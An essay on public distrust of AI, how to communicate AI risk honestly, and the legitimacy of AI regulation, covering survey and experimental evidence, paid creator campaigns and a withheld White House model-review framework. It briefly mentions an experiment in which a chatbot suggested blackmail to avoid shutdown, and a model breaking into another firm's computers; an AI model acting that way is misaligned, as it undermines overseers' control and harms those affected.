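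A newer approach is to make the danger personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write stories with an AI about how a distant policy risk could affect their own lives. The stories made such risks feel closer. But the paper warns that the personal side could overshadow the political one, and that adding detail does not always make a story more credible. Added detail should make people think a story less likely. If there is a 10% chance that an AI system shuts down the power grid, and a 50% chance that such a shutdown would happen in winter, the chance of a winter shutdown is only 5%.

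### Informing people without persuading them

Researchers who study warnings about AI often treat more fear as success. The Existential Risk Observatory, for example, counted any increase in a person's estimate of the chance of extinction as greater awareness, even a rise from 90% to 95%.

The articles and videos raised participants' average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3%, moving it from below to above the mean of 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Compared with the researchers' median of 5%, participants were already too worried at the start. The researchers could be wrong, and they answered a somewhat different question, but communicators who want accuracy need to measure something other than alarm. They could test whether people can explain how a catastrophe might happen and why some experts doubt it.

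*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tested five rules for writing that aims to inform: leaving the decision to the reader, giving both benefits and risks, admitting uncertainty, saying how good the evidence is, and correcting common misunderstandings in advance. British adults read either a persuasive text based on official material or a version rewritten to follow the rules.

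Participants trusted the balanced and persuasive versions of a text on Covid-19 vaccines about equally. When the text was about a new nuclear power plant, they rated the balanced version 4.92 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70. In both experiments, people who were already sceptical of the vaccine or of nuclear power trusted the balanced version more. Yet those who read the persuasive text about the power plant were more supportive of building it, even though they trusted it less. Writers may therefore have to give up some trust if they want to win more support.

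Kerr and colleagues tested only texts in favor of vaccines and nuclear power, not warnings about a danger. If their results also apply to warnings about AI, campaigners would earn more trust from people who doubt the danger by including the best reasons to think catastrophe unlikely, but they might alarm fewer people.

### What candour costs

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trade-off in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen said in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*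 that people who hesitate after hearing about real drawbacks have reasons that officials can still discuss with them.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were already hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that important information was missing. People's accounts of why they changed their minds are not always reliable, but these are consistent with the experiments.

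Candour means expressing as much doubt as the evidence warrants, and no more. In 2025 the CDC stopped saying that vaccines do not cause autism and began saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old wording, the new wording or neither. The new wording made people think vaccines were riskier and lowered their trust in the CDC.

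Saying only that AI might kill everyone has the same weakness as the CDC's new wording, because it leaves out how likely this is. But experts disagree far more about AI than about vaccines, so an honest account of AI has to include that disagreement, for example by giving both the researchers' median estimate and their much higher mean.

### When AI companies disclose or redact

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument much like Petersen's in August 2026. He wrote that being honest about risks is no worse for a company's credibility than avoiding the subject, and may be better, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). The vaccine experiments give this some support, although a health agency does not profit from frightening people about its product. Anyone who accepts the hype objection will hear a chief executive's general warning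 as advertising. An executive consultant quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) thought the warnings could be sincere, but listeners cannot easily tell whether they are.

Specific disclosures are harder to dismiss, especially when they include the company's own mistakes. A company that reports only that its model broke into another firm's computers may seem to be boasting about the model's abilities. If it adds that its staff failed to notice, people can reasonably take that admission more seriously because it gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

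Because admitting an incident can lower public trust, companies also have a reason to stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 2 points of trust if it admits an incident and 10 points if it hides the incident and someone finds out. Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20% (2 ÷ 10). Petersen and colleagues' results do not remove this incentive, because they compared candour with vague reassurance, and a company that hides an incident makes no vague statement for people to distrust. Outsiders may have no way to find out about escaped AI agents, so a company that cares only about its reputation will be least candid where the public most depends on its candour.

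When a company redacts a safety report, readers can see that something is missing. The company may have good reasons, because some details could help hackers or rival developers. But readers cannot tell whether it removed information for those reasons or to avoid embarrassment, and people who already distrust the company will probably assume the worst. The company could say what kind of information it removed and why. It could also let an outsider read the full report and state publicly whether the missing parts would change the report's conclusions. That would help only readers who trust the outsider, but more readers may trust a university researcher than the company.

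### Paid warnings

Some AI safety groups now pay people who already have an audience to warn the public about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views in total for 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their content during the course to AI's effects on society.

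A paid video can be accurate, but payment affects what viewers can infer from it. When a science presenter warns about AI without being paid, viewers can assume that the presenter found the argument convincing. A paid presenter might have made the same video anyway, or might not believe the argument at all. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI for his science channel, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who know about the payment and his opinion can judge the video on its arguments, without treating it as his endorsement.

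A label can disclose that a company or charity paid for a particular video. A fellowship is harder to disclose, because it influences which subjects a creator chooses over several weeks, and someone who sees one short clip will not notice this. Creators could name the programme in every video they make about AI while they take part. Some viewers would discount what they say, but if viewers discovered the funding later, they might distrust the unpaid videos too, and David Sacks could cite it as evidence of what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The same reasoning applies to the industry's side, where Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed political groups that attack the safety movement.

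Besides money, the need for an audience can distort these videos, because it gives creators a strong incentive to lead with the most frightening detail they can find. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It went on to get 10 million views.

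### Trust in those who deserve it

Amodei calls the public's dislike of AI a crisis of trust, which suggests that the cure is more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should instead be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". O'Neill's example is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and would have been better off trusting less.

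Suppose people hear 100 claims about AI, half of them true. One listener believes 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, accepting 85 claims and judging 55 correctly. Another believes 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, accepting only 40 claims but judging 80 correctly. A pollster would find the first listener much more trusting, and a campaign to raise trust might make the second more like the first.

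People cannot use polls about trust to decide whom to believe. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, points out that pollsters ask about whole professions, while people have to decide whether to believe a particular person about a particular matter. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll trusted university researchers most, but some university researchers take money from AI companies or know little about AI safety. An engineer at a distrusted company may also be the only person who saw a test go wrong.

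People need evidence about a speaker's honesty, competence and motives to place trust well. Audits and inspections are supposed to provide it, but O'Neill observes that public trust generally fell during the decades when institutions faced growing demands to account for themselves. O'Neill suggests that one reason is that much of the information was useless to non-experts. A long technical report on an AI model could easily have the same fault. Most people would find it easier to use a short public record of what a company promised to test before each release and whether outside inspectors agreed that it had run those tests.

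## Whether rules made amid distrust are accepted as legitimate

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, yet two-thirds have little or no confidence that it can regulate AI effectively. Whether they would accept an AI law despite these doubts depends on its policy legitimacy. People see a rule as legitimate when they accept that its makers had the right to make it and did so properly, even if they dislike the rule itself.

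### Where legitimacy comes from

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, traced legitimacy to two sources. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people a rule affects, or their representatives, a say in it, and output legitimacy comes from solving the problem. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between participation and results. She judges that process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

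People may accept rules they had no part in making if the results are good. Hardly anyone votes on the standards for aircraft engines, and most passengers accept them because planes seldom crash. Rules against AI catastrophe cannot easily earn acceptance this way, because if no catastrophe happens, supporters will say that the rules worked and critics will say that the danger was never real. Such rules therefore depend more than most on participation and fair process. But Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that a good process, though indispensable, cannot replace participation or good results.

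### Why distrustful people ask for more government

People who distrust their government often want it to regulate more, which puzzled economists long before AI became a political issue. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains this with a model it sums up as "Government is bad, but business is worse."

In the model, some people are honest and others are not. Anyone may start a business, but a dishonest owner's business does more harm, such as pollution, than it adds in output. Voters can leave this unrestricted or require owners to get an official's permission. Officials are no more honest than anyone else. Honest officials refuse every application as a precaution, while dishonest ones give permission for a bribe, which honest owners will not pay. A harmful business therefore opens only when a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official and the business is productive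 enough to cover the bribe, as half of them are.

Let h be the share of people who are honest and e the harm from each dishonest owner's business. Output per business is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny bonus for honesty, society's total gain or loss is

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − h) × e

with regulation: (1 − h)² ÷ 2 × (3/4 − e)

The 1/2 is the average output of all businesses, and the 3/4 is the average among those that can afford the bribe. If e is 2, the totals are:

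| Honest share of the population | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.50 | −0.63 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 90% | +0.30 | −0.01 |

When fewer than about 73% of people are honest, regulation by corrupt officials does less damage than no regulation. A complete ban on private business would do no net damage, so people in a dishonest society have reason to want even more control than they already have.

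This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Corrupt regulation helps in the model because the bribe deters the less productive half of the harmful businesses. A leading AI company could afford almost any bribe, so a corrupt licensing office would stop small developers and approve the firms with the most powerful systems. An American who thinks the government is corrupt would therefore have less reason to support AI licensing than the model implies.

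Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that opening a business took more official steps where people were less trusting. Distrust explained about a third of the variation, although the relationship did not hold among poor countries. Differences between individuals were much smaller. People who distrusted major companies favored government responsibility by only about 0.2 points more on a ten-point scale. The closest test of the claim about corrupt governments comes from former communist countries, where people who distrusted their government were slightly more likely, by about 3 percentage points, to prefer a planned economy.

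Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, object that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust both officials and companies, so their general distrust alone does not show whether they want more intervention. Among more than 100,000 people in 37 countries, they found no clear relationship between general trust and support for intervention. Support was more closely related to whether people trusted the state or major companies more. Those who trusted the state more wanted more intervention, and those who trusted companies more wanted less, even if they distrusted people in general.

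Trust in companies also mattered much more than trust in the state. On a scale of 0 to 100, support for intervention was about 9 points lower among people with complete trust in companies than among those with none. The same difference in trust in the state went with support only about 2 points higher, which could be chance. The economist Pál Czeglédi attributes this kind of imbalance to people's biased view of what government intervention costs society. Whatever the reason, it helps to explain the American attitude to AI. Distrust of companies creates demand for rules, and distrust of the government may do little to reduce it. (Bullock and colleagues found a larger role for trust in government in Americans' support for slowing AI, so the imbalance may be smaller for this technology.)

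Distrust could still make it harder to write a law that most people accept. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that trusting people held more moderate views on government intervention. A distrustful country may therefore have more people who want AI banned and more who want it left unregulated, and a moderate law would disappoint both groups.

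### What kind of AI rules do people prefer?

Americans doubted the government's ability to manage AI well before ChatGPT. In a June 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 82% said that AI or robots should be carefully managed. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41% for technology companies.

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) cites this survey as evidence that Americans prefer regulation led by industry. But Zhang and Dafoe asked about confidence, and someone can think Google more capable than Congress without wanting Google to write its own rules. In the 2019 European data that Wilczek and colleagues analysed, 58% of 7,855 people said public intervention was needed to keep AI ethical, while 18% thought the industry could deal with the matter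 itself. People who worried that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to were more likely to want government rules but no more likely to want self-regulation, which makes sense because a company is a poor judge of complaints against itself.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing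 and warfare.

Respondents chose 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and the choice could not reveal anything about it. In the other 57%, the share who chose safety must have been about

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The preference for government over technology firms was only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, about 53% chose the government's proposal when the two differed on this point. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favored government authority, Brazilians slightly favored firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred the government.

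Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people wanted AI regulated at all. People who saw AI as a risk were more supportive of regulation. These results seem to favor the view that people respond to the danger itself, though the analysis controlled for perceived risk, so it would miss any effect that distrust has by making AI seem more dangerous.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI rules, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, does not match what Americans want and risks undermining public confidence. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it measured which proposals people liked, while legitimacy depends on whether they would accept one they had rejected. Conflict could still arise because the people who write AI rules mostly have high education, high income and professional or managerial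 jobs, and respondents with all three favored safety much less strongly than those with none.

### Should policy follow experts or the public?

Even if officials knew what the public feared, they would have to decide how much weight to give those fears. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they should not simply turn public fear into law. People tend to neglect probability, so a vivid disaster can frighten them almost as much when it is very unlikely as when it is fairly likely. A law meant to calm them may waste money that could have saved more lives elsewhere, or hold back a technology that would have prevented other deaths. Sunstein wants officials to weigh costs and benefits with experts' help, and to answer unfounded fears with information.

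Sunstein's argument is stronger if fear of AI mostly reflects distrust, because a popular new chief executive might then calm the public without making any AI system safer. Rules based only on public concern would also neglect problems the public overlooks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios of AI failures. Participants readily recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with developers' choices about data or design.

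Brian Wynne, the British sociologist who worked on the European focus groups about GM food, has long argued that experts overlook things too. After the Chernobyl disaster, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials restricted sheep sales and told farmers that the problem would pass within about three weeks, but on some farms the restrictions lasted for decades. Scientists had relied on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium tightly, but these hills were largely acid peat, where grass keeps absorbing it. They also did not ask the farmers what they knew about hill grazing. The farmers grew to distrust official advice, which was reasonable given its record.

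Distrust can also be a legitimate part of a risk estimate. Suppose experts think a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident if the company follows its safety procedures and a 10% chance if it does not. Someone who is 90% sure that the company will follow them should put the risk at 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). Someone who is only 50% sure should put it at 5.5%, even though the two agree about the technology. An expert who quotes only the 1% is assuming that the company will follow its procedures.

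Kahan and several colleagues, including Paul Slovic, criticized Sunstein's book on different grounds in 2006. They argued that many fears express a view of how society should be run, so officials cannot treat them as mere errors. A citizen who objects to a few billionaires risking everyone's future may still object after learning that the risk is lower than they thought. Sunstein replied that such people can still be wrong about the facts, and that people could die if a government acts on their mistake. Another difficulty with Kahan's argument is that, if fears express values, a law based on one group's fears imposes that group's values on everyone else.

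AI catastrophe is a hard case for both sides. Sunstein's approach works best when experts broadly agree, and AI researchers do not. Following the experts would not necessarily lead to milder rules either. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion), and the researchers' median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of power is higher, at 5%. An official who accepted the 1% figure and weighed costs against benefits might well want stricter rules than the United States has now.

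Wynne's argument justifies restrictions only when distrust follows from how an institution behaves. The farmers had watched official predictions fail. But Democrats' and Republicans' relative confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI reversed after an election, and some of that distrust is surely about who won, which would be a poor reason to restrict a technology.

### A framework the public cannot read

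The American government's review of advanced AI has largely bypassed this dispute because the public has not seen the rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a 30-day window for the government to review leading AI models before their release. Trump presented the review as voluntary, according to The Next Web. That month, officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

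The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would learn the details. People quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and excludes open models. The government classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models to review, but not the framework itself. An official told reporters that the White House was still not obliged to "broadcast" it.

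The framework is weak on all three sources of legitimacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft that was not released for public comment. Outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. They may also be unable to judge the results. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews.

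Some secrecy is reasonable. A company that knows the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help hackers. But neither reason justifies hiding who decides whether a model passes, what happens if it fails, or how a company can appeal. Universities, for example, publish their marking rules while keeping their exam papers secret.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that it violates the rule of law and risks becoming as prescriptive as licensing. A piece on the website of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the power of large technology companies, objected that only participating companies would know the details and that the framework seemed to miss many of the main safety concerns. In cultural theory's terms, the White House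 has given both individualists and egalitarians a reason to object. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

This criticism comes from specialists, and most Americans have probably never heard of the framework. They may be no more troubled by it than by obscure rules on bank reserves. A serious accident could change that quickly, since people would then learn that the government had reviewed the model in private, under rules that AI companies had helped shape.

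### What governments do with public comments

Publishing a draft and inviting comments is the usual way to involve the public. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how three governments did this for AI.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical AI |
| Time allowed | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 | 9 days in 2024 |
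| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) |
| What the government did next | Said it had listened, without showing how | Published a reply and set up a temporary expert group | Published a nearly unchanged roadmap six days later |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, and that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust. The verdict on Australia seems harsh, since its government also held public meetings and explained how comments had led to the expert group. They also complain that less than 1% of each population responded, but expecting more is unrealistic, since 1% of Americans is more than three million people.

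A larger response would not necessarily have been more representative, because people who comment on a technical document mostly have a strong interest in it. In the American consultation, for instance, anonymous contributors strongly favored open-source AI. A government that followed its commenters' wishes might move further from public opinion, but ignoring them could teach people that commenting is pointless. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Aaronson and Moreno did not measure whether the three consultations changed anyone's trust, so their warning is plausible but untested.

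### Can better procedures win acceptance?

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about the police and courts, and concluded that they obeyed the law largely because they thought the authorities used fair procedures. In later experiments, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. If that holds for AI, even fair procedures will do little to persuade someone who thinks the danger is a hoax to accept a law that slows development.

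Independent standards are the most popular remedy, with 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll. There is also some evidence that outside control builds trust. Of the measures Slovic tested, a local board with the power to close a nuclear plant raised trust the most. But both results concern hypothetical bodies that had made no unpopular decisions. The CDC was once a trusted source of expert advice, but it lost the trust of most Republicans and then of most Democrats. An AI standards body would be better protected against such a loss if both parties chose its members, their terms outlasted a presidency, and it published its reasons. It should also hear complaints, because many Europeans worried that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to. These are sensible precautions, but nobody appears to have tested whether they make people accept AI rules they dislike.

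Citizens' assemblies have more of a record. A government picks perhaps a hundred people by lot, so that they roughly resemble the population, and they hear from experts and campaigners before making recommendations. This brings in people who would never have answered a call for comments. Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion, among other subjects, and most of them recommended legalizing abortion. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution, and the losing side largely accepted the result. The assembly may have helped win that acceptance, but the referendum probably mattered more because it gave every voter a say.

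An assembly's approval does not guarantee lasting public support, as a similar experiment in Canada showed. An assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system in 2004, and 58% of voters backed it in 2005, just short of the 60% required. When the province voted on the proposal again in 2009, only 39% supported it.

Assemblies can also lower support for the political system. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked Belgians to react to invented decisions, some of which followed a citizens' panel. People expressed more support for the system when the government adopted the panel's recommendations than when politicians decided alone, and less when it rejected them. So a government that consults citizens about AI and then ignores them may end up with less support than one that never consults them.

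A citizens' assembly would need experts to estimate the chance that an AI system will escape human control. But it could decide how much risk is acceptable, how long a delay is justified to reduce it, and who should have the power to stop a release. Kahan would want citizens heard on these questions of value, while Sunstein's experts would still supply the estimates. Members would first need to see the existing rules, which in the United States would require the White House to publish its framework.
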